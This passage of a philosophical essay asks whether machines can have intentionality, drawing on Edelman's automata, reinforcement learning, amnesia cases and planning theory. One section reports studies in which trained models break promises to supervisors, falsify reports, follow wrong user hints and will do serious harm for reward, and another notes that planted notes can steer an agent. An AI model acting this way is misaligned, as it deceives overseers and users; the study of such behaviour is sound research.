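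The rule Edelman describes for Darwin III involves no prediction. A value signal strengthens the active connections whether or not the creature had any reason to expect success. But Krichmar reports that the later devices built associations between predicted and observed value, which is the comparison in δ. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys in the 1990s provide biological support for this comparison, showing that dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward and much less to one the animal has learned to expect.

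Developers of language models often use a method called GRPO, which Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The average takes the place of V in the simpler rule. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

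The mathematics, then, gives little reason to say that Edelman's devices have values and reinforcement learners don't. One difference is that reinforcement learning usually reduces everything to a single number. This assumes that all goals and purposes can be treated as maximizing a reward signal, an assumption that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls a dogma. Hunger and fear in Edelman's account might not combine into a single number. But an engineer could build a learner with several reward signals, so this difference is unlikely to be what separates minds from machines.

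Another difference is where the signal comes from. Reeke and Edelman required the value that controlled changes in the automaton's connections to come from circuits within its own nervous system, not from outside criteria. A language model's grader, the process that scores its answers, is usually separate from the model. Yet Reeke and Edelman also wrote that the same networks could do various tasks depending on what they themselves, as "external agents of 'evolution,'" decided the networks should find adaptive. It is hard to see why the location should matter so much, since moving the grader's code into the same file as the model would not give the model a value it had lacked.

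The timing of the signal seems more important. Darwin III's value circuits were part of the creature and could keep changing it whenever it acted. A language model's grader normally plays no part after training. When people use the model, it responds with dispositions that reward has shaped, but no value signal strengthens or weakens them according to how its answers turn out.

### Selection or instruction

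Edelman's contrast between instruction and selection from a varied stock might still separate his devices from trained networks.

The first stage of a language model's training looks more like instruction, since the text supplies the correct next token. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and moves all the weights in the direction that reduces it. A new network does contain variety, because its weights start out random, but gradient descent uses the right answer to calculate an improvement to the whole network rather than relying on a good variant to arise by chance.

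Darwin III also learned by adjusting the strengths of fixed connections, so it too altered its units instead of choosing among them. This makes the contrast less sharp than Edelman's language suggests. Darwin III still differed in that its learning rule used only the activity of the two connected cells and a general signal of success, without calculating what a particular connection should have done.

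Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, at least where behavior is concerned, because training amplifies the better of the model's own answers and nobody has to supply the right one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict what this process will do. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of the model's answers, and those answers score an average of Ā above the rest of their groups, then each batch of training increases the behavior's weight by

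Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior found in 20% of answers therefore gains ten times as much per batch as an equally advantageous one found in 2%, and a behavior that never appears gains nothing. A related equation predicted how much reward the model would gain in training. After its developers had fitted the constant on one run, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

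Soubki and colleagues go further and derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a model in training it reads:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the model's answers. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor ω. The second term is zero when each answer's s stays the same from step to step. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user's suggestion, and one step multiplies the probability of each of these by 1.2. Their share rises to 48%, and the covariance between ω and s equals this increase, 0.08.

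The equation follows from the definition of ω, and its general form holds for any training step that redistributes probability among answers a model could already give. It would hold even if a teacher dictated the answers, so we can't use it to determine whether training is a form of natural selection or of instruction.

A finished language model is therefore the product of both instruction and selection. Instruction from text gives it a large repertoire of behavior, and reinforcement learning selects from that repertoire. This is more like breeding than natural selection because people choose the criterion, but people also chose it for Darwin III. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolutionary dynamics can plausibly operate within living brains. If they are right, Edelman was at least partly right about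 animals, but this would not show that selection is the only way to acquire categories.

### Whose values, and what is at stake

Many people will object to this comparison because the values in Edelman's automata are arbitrary, as he himself said. If his team had given Darwin III the value "not seeing is better than seeing", it would have learned to look away from things and been no worse off, whereas an animal whose value system favored looking away from food would starve.

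One objection is that a machine's values belong to its designers, who put them there for their own purposes. Another is that nothing can go well or badly for the machine, so calling its signals "values" is only a figure of speech.

Freeman (2000), in *Emotion is Essential to All Intentional Behaviors*, makes a complaint similar to the first. He argues that theories on which the brain stores representations of things, each labeled with its value for the organism, do not explain how a brain creates goals. In his own account, brains organize their own goals. His criticism applies to Edelman's devices as well as to conventional programs. Edelman's devices stored no labeled representations, but their goals came from the people who built the value circuits.

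The second complaint goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism survives only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. Its existence is therefore precarious, and it has needs. A machine that corrects its course toward a target has no needs of this kind, however purposeful it looks. Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007) with the example of bacteria that swim toward sugar. Sugar is food only for a creature that can metabolize it, so in his view even a bacterium lives in a world that has meaning for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living things. This argument is about consciousness, so it bears on intentionality only if the two go together.

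The usual reply to the complaint about designers is that our own values came from evolution. Nobody chooses to like sugar or fear heights, and we have those dispositions because they helped our ancestors reproduce. If values must originate in the creature that has them, humans have none either. This reply seems right to me, though it doesn't answer Freeman's question about how new goals arise.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about stakes, which doesn't depend on where values come from. Jonas could agree that evolution gave animals their values and still say that an animal has something to lose. But evolution did not fit those values neatly to survival. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies, and parents of many species risk their lives for their young. So even a living thing's values can differ from what keeps it alive, and it isn't obvious why only what keeps it alive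 should make its states about anything.

Defenders of the argument from life must also say which features of life intentionality requires. A robot that must find a charger before its battery runs out has a need of a sort. Defenders can reply that a robot with a flat battery is still intact and will start again when someone charges it, whereas a starved animal cannot be revived. That difference is real, but if it is the one that matters, intentionality requires a body that has to keep rebuilding itself, and an engineer might someday make one. The argument would then exclude language models and present-day robots, but not all machines.

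The main gap in the argument is the step from having stakes to having states that are about things. A mathematician's belief can be about prime numbers even though it makes no difference to her survival. Perhaps only a creature with something at stake could come to have such a belief. Jonas and Thompson give reasons to think that significance began with life, but this doesn't establish that it can't arise in another way.

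### What trained models come to pursue

Recent experiments offer some evidence about how reinforcement learning affects what a model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models come to pursue whatever their grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims to help behaves the same as one that pursues a high score whenever helping earns that score.

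The researchers, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how a model behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

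Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of trials in which each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
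| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The early version's honesty depended only slightly on what it believed about the grader, while the late version's depended on it heavily. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

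The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the trend has a plausible explanation. A habit that earns reward in one kind of task may be useless in another, but working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post presenting a toy mathematical model, predicts on similar grounds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

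These results count against the simple claim that a machine's values are its designers' values. Developers choose the reward, but not necessarily what the model will pursue. Soubki and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller model. They trained it on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, following them was a good way to earn the reward, and the model went on to follow almost every wrong hint in later tests.

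The value rule changed Darwin III's connections, but the automaton had no representation of the rule and so could not have acted on a mistaken view of it. The late version of o3 did act on a mistaken view of what earns reward, since the documents about its grader were fiction. A functionalist could reasonably call this a false belief. That would not settle whether the state has meaning in its own right, because the model got its concept of a grader from human writing and from training that humans designed.

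None of this shows that reward is good for the model. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader. They deliberately include both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Only models of the second kind would look much like a creature protecting itself.

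Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, looked for signs of this in a large model they had trained on 80 kinds of task known to be open to cheating. The model became willing to do serious harm to get a high score on its current task. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond that task. On Jonas's view, we would expect this of a system with goals but no needs. But a model that resisted being shut down would not refute him either, since training can produce self-protective behavior whether or not anything is at stake for the system.

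## What kind of memory the argument requires

The argument's seventh premise is that a computer lacks the kind of memory that intentionality requires. Edelman takes memory to be a changed readiness to sort and respond, so he would say that exact reproduction is the wrong test. He would therefore reject the obvious objection that a phone can hold more text than anyone could memorize and can reproduce it without error.

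### Memory without a stored copy

Israel Rosenfield, a physician and historian who drew on Edelman's work, defended this view in *The Invention of Memory* (1988). He thought that recognizing a table consists in the brain organizing new sensations much as it organized similar ones before. He rejected the model on which a person retrieves a description of tables and matches it against what she sees. Clancey (1991), in *Review of Rosenfield's The Invention of Memory*, explained Rosenfield's view to AI researchers, most of whom at the time modeled knowledge as descriptions that a program looks up.

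Clancey quotes the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who wrote in 1932 that a tennis player never simply repeats an old stroke. She builds each stroke from her current posture and the needs of the game, which she can do only after years of practice. Clancey thought that even reciting a phone number works like this, which is why sitting at the keypad can help someone recall it.

Rosenfield's evidence came largely from old clinical cases. In 1865 Armand Trousseau described a patient who could not repeat the word "student" but could repeat "all the students". If the brain kept the word in a single place, damage there should have impaired both. Perception also depends on context. When the "sh" in "gray ship" is fairly long and experimenters lengthen the silence before it, listeners hear "great ship". These findings count against a store with one slot for each word or sound. They don't show that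 the brain stores nothing, because a patient might still have the word stored but need the right cue to retrieve it.

Neuroscientists still study the physical trace of a memory, which Richard Semon named the engram in 1904. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* quotes his definition, an "enduring though primarily latent modification" that a stimulus leaves. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues tagged the cells in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it received shocks in one box. They later switched those cells on with light while the mouse was in a different box, and it froze. Edelman could accept this result, since strengthened synapses are lasting traces too, and he denied only that the trace is a replica of what happened.

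### Whether a network's weights are copies

Neural networks don't obviously keep replicas either. Take a tiny network of the kind the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, with three units that can each be +1 or −1. To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1), we set the connection between each pair of units to the product of their values:

w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = +1, w₂₃ = −1

Suppose the network starts in the wrong state, (+1, +1, +1). Unit 2 adds up the signals from the other two units, each multiplied by the weight of its connection: (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = −2. The total is negative, so unit 2 switches to −1, which restores the pattern. No single connection contains the pattern, and a larger network can store several patterns in the same set of connections.

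Reeke and Edelman also complained that the designers of such networks still treated memory as a replica of information given in the world. They pointed out that human memory depends heavily on context and emotion and is often inaccurate. Rosenfield objected that the weights were static and that programmers had prepared the networks' generalizations in advance by choosing how to code the inputs. He thought such a network could not recognize a smudged letter unless someone had programmed it to.

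The complaint about replicas is fair when applied to the three-unit network, which is designed only to restore a pattern, but the complaint about coding is outdated because networks now learn to read smudged letters from raw images. Edelman's own automaton, Darwin III, also had a memory much like a network's. It kept no coded record of what it had met. Experience changed its connection strengths, and its memory consisted in recognizing and sorting objects from familiar classes more readily. The same description reasonably fits what training does to a language model's weights.

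Weights can still amount to a copy in some cases. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them word for word. The models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The novel is in the weights only as a readiness to produce each next word, so a memory can be both a changed readiness and a copy. A person's memory of a poem learned by heart is presumably similar.

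The timing of the change is a better candidate for the difference, but memory by Edelman's definition doesn't require change during use. On Clancey's reading of Rosenfield, the brain's procedures change during perception, so perceiving is itself learning, whereas ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights. But if Edelman's team had frozen Darwin III's connections after training, the automaton would have kept its memory in Edelman's sense, because it would still have followed and sorted objects as it had learned to. It would only have stopped acquiring new dispositions.

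Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, instead counts a trace of the past as memory only if it helps keep the organism alive. On this account, a bent branch keeps a trace of past forces but doesn't remember them, because the bend plays no part in regulating the tree's survival. A fungus that regrows toward a place where it once found food does remember, because the change in its structure helps it survive. Šekrst likewise treats intentionality as a living thing's concern for its own continued integrity. By that test, a language model's weights hold no memory, however much they change, because the model has no stake in its own survival. The contrast between copies and readiness plays no part in that conclusion.

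### What H.M. kept

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory. Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Procedural memory consists of skills and habits. Semantic memory stores facts and meanings, without recall of when one learned them. Episodic memory stores particular events in one's own past. Edelman meant recategorical memory as an account of how memory in general works, not as another of these kinds.

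Much of the evidence for these distinctions comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed large parts of the inner temporal lobes on both sides of Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Later tests found no deficit in his perception, reasoning or abstract thinking, but a severe loss of long-term memory (*Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*). He could hold information for about 30 seconds (*From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*).

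In 1957, Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that in April 1955 he had given the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, when he was 29. He had to have a belief about the date to be wrong about it, and nothing suggests that this belief was less about the date than anyone else's.

H.M. could also still learn. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he did not remember the task from one day to the next. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against concluding that skill needs no factual knowledge, since H.M. used spoken instructions every time. He also acquired some lasting knowledge of his surroundings. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day.

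Some patients lose the recent past even faster. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people with severe amnesia after autoimmune encephalitis inflamed the hippocampus on both sides. One of them forgot things within seconds or minutes and scored 0 out of 5 when asked about the date. He repeatedly felt that he had only just become conscious, and said it was as if he had woken from "a three-minute nap". All three stayed awake and responsive and could describe their experiences. His remark about the nap is about himself and the last few minutes, even though he can't recall them.

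*The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes another amnesic man, who married in 1933 but went on introducing his wife as his fiancée. He had the right woman in mind but described her in an outdated way. He once concluded that it must be Sunday because he was wearing a suit.

Rosenfield drew a more skeptical conclusion from the case of Mr. Baud, which two French doctors published in 1913 and Clancey (1993) retells in *The Biology of Consciousness*. Baud had spent thirteen years in a hospital in La Rochelle and could remember nothing specific from more than twenty seconds earlier. He said he had visited La Rochelle some time ago and never gone back. He also said he saw his mistress every Saturday and had last seen her "last Saturday". Rosenfield argued that these words could not mean a specific Saturday, because Baud had no idea what day it was. Clancey compares Baud to a program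 with a stock of definitions and scripts that has been running for only twenty seconds. Such a program could work out that someone who goes every Saturday must have gone last Saturday.

The comparison aptly describes how Baud reached his answer, but Rosenfield's conclusion seems too strong. A sailor who has lost track of the days can still wonder what his family did last Saturday, and "last Saturday" refers to a particular day whether or not he could find it on a calendar. Baud's answer was false because he was in the hospital on the Saturday before the interview.

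### Imagining and understanding the future

People with amnesia often have trouble imagining their future as well as remembering their past. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". K.C., a Canadian man who suffered widespread brain damage in a motorcycle accident, could not recall any event from his life, though he remembered most of the facts he had learned before the accident. He too seemed unable to imagine his own future.

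Demis Hassabis and colleagues tested this ability directly in 2007. They asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in detail. *From memory to prospection* reports that some patients could picture only the sky, while healthy participants described whole scenes. Four of the five patients were impaired, mainly in fitting the parts of a scene together in space.

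One leading explanation, proposed by Hassabis and his colleague Eleanor Maguire, is that remembering, imagining and finding one's way all require constructing a coherent scene, which depends on the hippocampus. The other is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, so anyone who can't retrieve those details has nothing to recombine.

The fifth patient, P01, described imagined experiences normally despite dense amnesia and the loss of half the volume of both hippocampi. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, found a similar case in Jon, who had been amnesic since childhood and had lost as much hippocampal volume. Both men kept some ability to recognize things they had seen before, and scans showed activity in what remained of the hippocampus. This remaining tissue may explain why they could still imagine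 experiences.

Researchers disagree about H.C., another person with amnesia since childhood. An early study found her impaired at imagining future events, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* concludes that she can do so. Amnesia is therefore linked to impaired imagination, though not in every case.

Being unable to picture a future event is also different from having no grasp of the future. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, argue against the common picture of amnesic people as trapped in the present. Part of the evidence comes from choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula

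V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what a delayed reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. With k at 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 today. Someone for whom only the present existed would have an enormous k. When Donna Kwan and colleagues tested K.C. in 2012, his discounting fell within the normal range.

Other abilities that seem to need episodic memory also survive its loss. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues report finding neither tendency in a person with episodic amnesia. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi how events might have gone differently, using tasks that did not draw on the patients' own pasts. Apart from a subtle difference, the patients did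 about as well as healthy people. They could add elements to an episode and rearrange its order to produce plausible alternatives.

### Which kind aboutness could need

If intentionality required episodic memory, H.M. could not have been wrong about the date, and K.C. could not have preferred a larger sum next month. It is much more plausible that these men had beliefs and preferences than that intentionality requires episodic memory.

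Edelman and colleagues would have to agree, since they accept that consciousness can survive the loss of the hippocampus. They also suggest that a person must be conscious of an act or feeling to form a lasting episodic memory of it. If so, lasting episodic memory depends on consciousness, rather than the reverse. For example, a person has to experience an event as a wedding or a car crash before she can remember it as one.

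A defender of the argument could object that H.M. and K.C. acquired their concepts before their injuries, while their episodic memory still worked. Jon's case partly answers this objection. His brain was injured around the time of his birth, yet he learned to speak, went to an ordinary school and acquired a normal stock of general knowledge. Part of his hippocampus still worked, so his case doesn't show that a person could learn all this without a working hippocampus. But he could not have built his concepts on a rich store of remembered events.

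Losing semantic memory has different effects. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described patients who were losing their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. Patients with this condition, now called semantic dementia, may come to call many kinds of animals "dog". Someone who no longer knows how goats differ from dogs still sees the animal in front of her, but it is doubtful how far she can think of it as a goat. Semantic memory therefore affects what a thought is about, or at least how finely it distinguishes things.

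None of these patients lost recategorical memory. They all still categorized things in ways shaped by past experience, so their cases can't show whether a creature without such memory could have states about things. Working memory is also hard to rule out as a requirement, because H.M. needed his 30 seconds of it to finish a sentence. The argument can require at most a lasting readiness to categorize and enough short-term memory to use it.

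### Memory in language models and agents

A language model's weights come closest to semantic and procedural memory. They let the model answer questions about Paris or write a sonnet, usually without any record of which text it learned this from. The context window is more like working memory, and an agent's saved notes are more like a diary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and keeps track of its state. The harness puts old notes back into the model's input.

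| Kind of memory | H.M. after surgery | Nearest counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working | Lasted about 30 seconds | The context window, which can hold hundreds of thousands of words |
| Procedural | He gained new skills over several days | Weights, which ordinary use does not change |
| Semantic | He kept old knowledge and learned little that was new | Weights, fixed when training ends |
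| Episodic | He formed no lasting memories of new events | Saved notes, when the harness loads them |

People often compare language models to amnesic patients. A model without access to today's date may respond as if it were still around the time its training data ends, much as H.M. thought it was 1953. But H.M.'s tracing improved from one day to the next, whereas a model with fixed weights doesn't carry new skills from one conversation to another.

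Within a conversation, however, something like recategorization takes place. If a user explains that a "dax" is any small green block and gives a few examples, a capable model will sort new blocks accordingly. The explanation changes how the model is disposed to respond without changing its weights, and the change lasts as long as the explanation stays in its context window. So anyone who says that a deployed model has no recategorical memory must mean that it has none that outlasts the text in that window.

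A system can have text available and still use it badly. *LongMemEval* (Di Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about details scattered through long chat histories, including some details that later messages had made out of date. The accuracy of commercial assistants and language models fell by about 30% when they had to keep track of information over many sessions. Developers have since reported much higher scores, so the figure is better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what current systems can do. An assistant has to recognize which old detail matters now, which is as much a problem of categorization as of storage.

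The remaining option is to change the weights during use. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage, then updated its weights on those notes. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it trained on new ones.

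This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, arises because new learning changes the same weights that store earlier learning. James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids it because the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly absorbs what the hippocampus has recorded. If they are right, a language model resembles a cortex without a hippocampus, and notes substitute for the hippocampus. Van Duijn and colleagues list memory among the subjects for future work on agents, so the engineering is unfinished. Nothing in these results suggests that a computer couldn't have weights that keep changing with experience, as Darwin III's connections did.

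### Whether notes are a system's own memory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that an agent's notes can be its beliefs. They discuss the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program records each character's observations in a file called a memory stream. A language model scores the entries for importance, selects those relevant to the situation, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that, for these characters, to believe something is to have a sentence to that effect in the stream, because such sentences combine with the character's goals to produce its behavior.

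In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a written record can be part of a mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears the same news, recalls the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. Their reasons are that Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

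Real diaries don't always meet these conditions. Encephalitis left Clive Wearing, an English musician, with one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record. He repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake, and often crossed out the earlier entries because he didn't believe he had been conscious when he wrote them. The diary was in his handwriting and within reach, but because he rejected what he read, it was not his memory in the way the notebook was Otto's.

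An agent's notes can come closer to Otto's notebook than to Wearing's diary, because the harness makes them available and the model usually acts on them without question. A stranger who gains access to the file can therefore add an entry that the model may act on. But a stranger could also write in Otto's notebook, and a misleading question can give Inga false memories.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a genuinely mental state must involve some original intentionality. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people use it as writing, so its intentionality is derived. Clark replied that not every part of a thought needs original intentionality. A person can imagine a Venn diagram, whose overlapping circles get their meaning from convention, and the imagining is still part of her thinking.

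Clark's reply works for Otto because Otto understands what he reads. His notebook extends a mind that already has thoughts about museums and streets. Clancey makes the related point that a written mark is a representation only when someone perceives it and takes it to mean something. The notes in Smallville would have to get their meaning from the model that reads them or from the people who built and watch the town. If the model's own states are about parties and neighbors, there is no strong reason to deny that its notes are part of its memory. If they aren't, adding more notes won't change that.

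## How plans depend on memory

The argument's fifth premise is that a creature can plan beyond the present scene only if its memory places it in space and time. To assess this premise, we need to know what planning involves besides doing something later, since an alarm clock set the night before rings at seven and nobody thinks it planned to.

### What a plan is

The most influential account is Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Many philosophers had tried to explain intentions as pairs of desires and beliefs. On that approach, a woman who raises her arm to hail a cab does so because she wants a cab and believes that this will get her one. Bratman thought this approach neglected intentions about the future. Someone can want to go to Japan next month, and believe she could, without having decided to go. Once she decides, she stops asking whether to go and starts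 thinking about tickets.

Plans in Bratman's sense are partial, so a person can decide to go to Japan before choosing an airline. They have layers, since going to Japan includes buying a ticket, which includes comparing prices. They are stable, so she keeps them unless she has reason to reconsider. They also limit later deliberation, because she no longer considers options that conflict with the trip. Makowski (2016) points out in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that Bratman sometimes treats intentions and plans as the same thing, although an intention to have a glass of wine may not need any further steps.

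In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people commit to plans instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and we are "not frictionless deliberators". The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

Some philosophers deny that an intention is a state a person retains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Thompson's view that to intend something is already to be under way with it. On this view, if I intend to visit the zoo on Thursday, I am already on the way to visiting it, however little I have done. But suppose I intend to walk home by the shortest route and then take a wrong turn. I am no longer on the shortest route, yet I still intend to take it. Something other than my progress must keep me aimed at it, and a retained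 intention is the obvious candidate.

### What a traveler has to retain

Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Suppose a traveler decides this on Thursday. She has arranged to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon, so she can't take the afternoon limousine to the airport. She compares a cab with a bus and chooses a cab at six. On Sunday she walks past a concert hall, sees that a string quartet is playing that evening, and keeps walking.

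| Step | What she has to retain from earlier decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing a Sunday flight with a Monday one | Nothing |
| Ruling out the limousine | That she is flying on Sunday and meeting her friend that afternoon |
| Comparing the cab with the bus | That she is flying on Sunday and will be free only after seeing her friend |
| Walking past the concert | That she has settled how to spend the evening |
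| Leaving at six | What she decided and when it applies |
| Raising her arm as a cab approaches | Only what she is doing at the moment |

All the steps draw on general knowledge, such as what a cab is. The middle steps also require her to retain the decision and keep treating it as settled. She doesn't need to remember making it, or her reasons. A traveler who has forgotten Thursday's deliberations can still catch the flight if she knows she is booked on it.

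The premise therefore seems right in a modest form. A plan needs something that preserves a decision and something that shows when and where to act on it. Memory of Edelman's kind could do this by making the traveler readier to leave when six o'clock comes, but in this example a diary entry and a clock would also work. The traveler doesn't have to picture the flight either, which matters because some people with amnesia can't imagine their own futures.

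### Plans as a program

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack used the theory to design an artificial agent. Their belief-desire-intention architecture represents the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working system with this kind of architecture was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987.

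In the 1988 design, one component generates ways to complete unfinished plans, and another generates options when the surroundings change. A filter then discards options that conflict with existing plans. The system weighs the remaining options against each other and adds the one it chooses to its stored plans. The filter has to be much quicker than the weighing to save any time, so the designers suggested simple checks, such as rejecting any option that overlaps in time with a planned action.

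A filter that rejected every option in conflict with the agent's plans would be dangerous, so the design includes an override. If the traveler were such a program, the filter would drop a museum visit on Sunday afternoon because it clashes with meeting her friend. A message that her child was ill would trigger the override, and the program would consider flying home early. The designers have to make the override sensitive enough to stop the agent when it should stop, but not so sensitive that the plans no longer limit deliberation.

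So an agent can be right to keep a plan that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. Suppose a late switch to the bus would save the traveler $5, but working this out and rearranging her evening would take time worth $8 to her. She does better not to reconsider. Bratman adds that people seldom make this calculation, which would itself take time. They rely on habits about when to reconsider, and he judges those habits by how well they serve people over the long run.

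This design uses memory to store plans, which the filter compares with each new option. Without them, the system would have to deliberate afresh about everything. But the store can be an ordinary data structure. The design doesn't require a value system or categories that the agent formed through experience, so anyone who thinks real plans need these has to explain what the stored plans lack.

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) argues that belief-desire-intention systems lack much of what people expect of an intention. He lists nine expectations, and only three concern planning: storing the results of deliberation, committing to a later action and coordinating with one's future self. Intentions also direct attention. A driver who decides to change the radio station, for example, may miss her exit even though the GPS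 announces it. If we know someone's plans, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her, but a belief-desire-intention system need not work that way.

People also expect that someone acting on an intention knows she is doing so. In one of Bridewell's examples, Amelia means to give away her old coat but can't find it, because her mother has already packed it in the donation box. Amelia delivers the box without knowing the coat is inside, so she has done what she intended but hasn't done it intentionally.

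Bridewell objects that researchers use the word "intention" for one or two functions out of many. He recommends building systems that perform some of these functions, asking what is still missing, and adding it. He does not conclude that machines can't have intentions.

He is less convincing about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He writes that it stores no deliberations that affect its later play, but AlphaGo kept the relevant part of its search from one move to the next. It still decided afresh what to play at every turn. The stored results made its next search more efficient but didn't commit it to any move, so a system can remember its deliberations and still have no plan.

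### Jays that store food for the morning

Edelman thought that long-range plans depend on language. Western scrub-jays, which hide food and return for it later, have no language, so they are a good test of this claim. Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, asked whether these birds would provide for a need they expected the next day.

Each bird woke on some mornings in a room where it received breakfast and on others in a room where it received none. During this phase the evening food was powdered, so the birds could not store it or learn by trial and error where storing food was useful. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole pieces of food and had access to both rooms. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that the eight birds stored on average about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.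 If the birds had no real preference, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in fifty.

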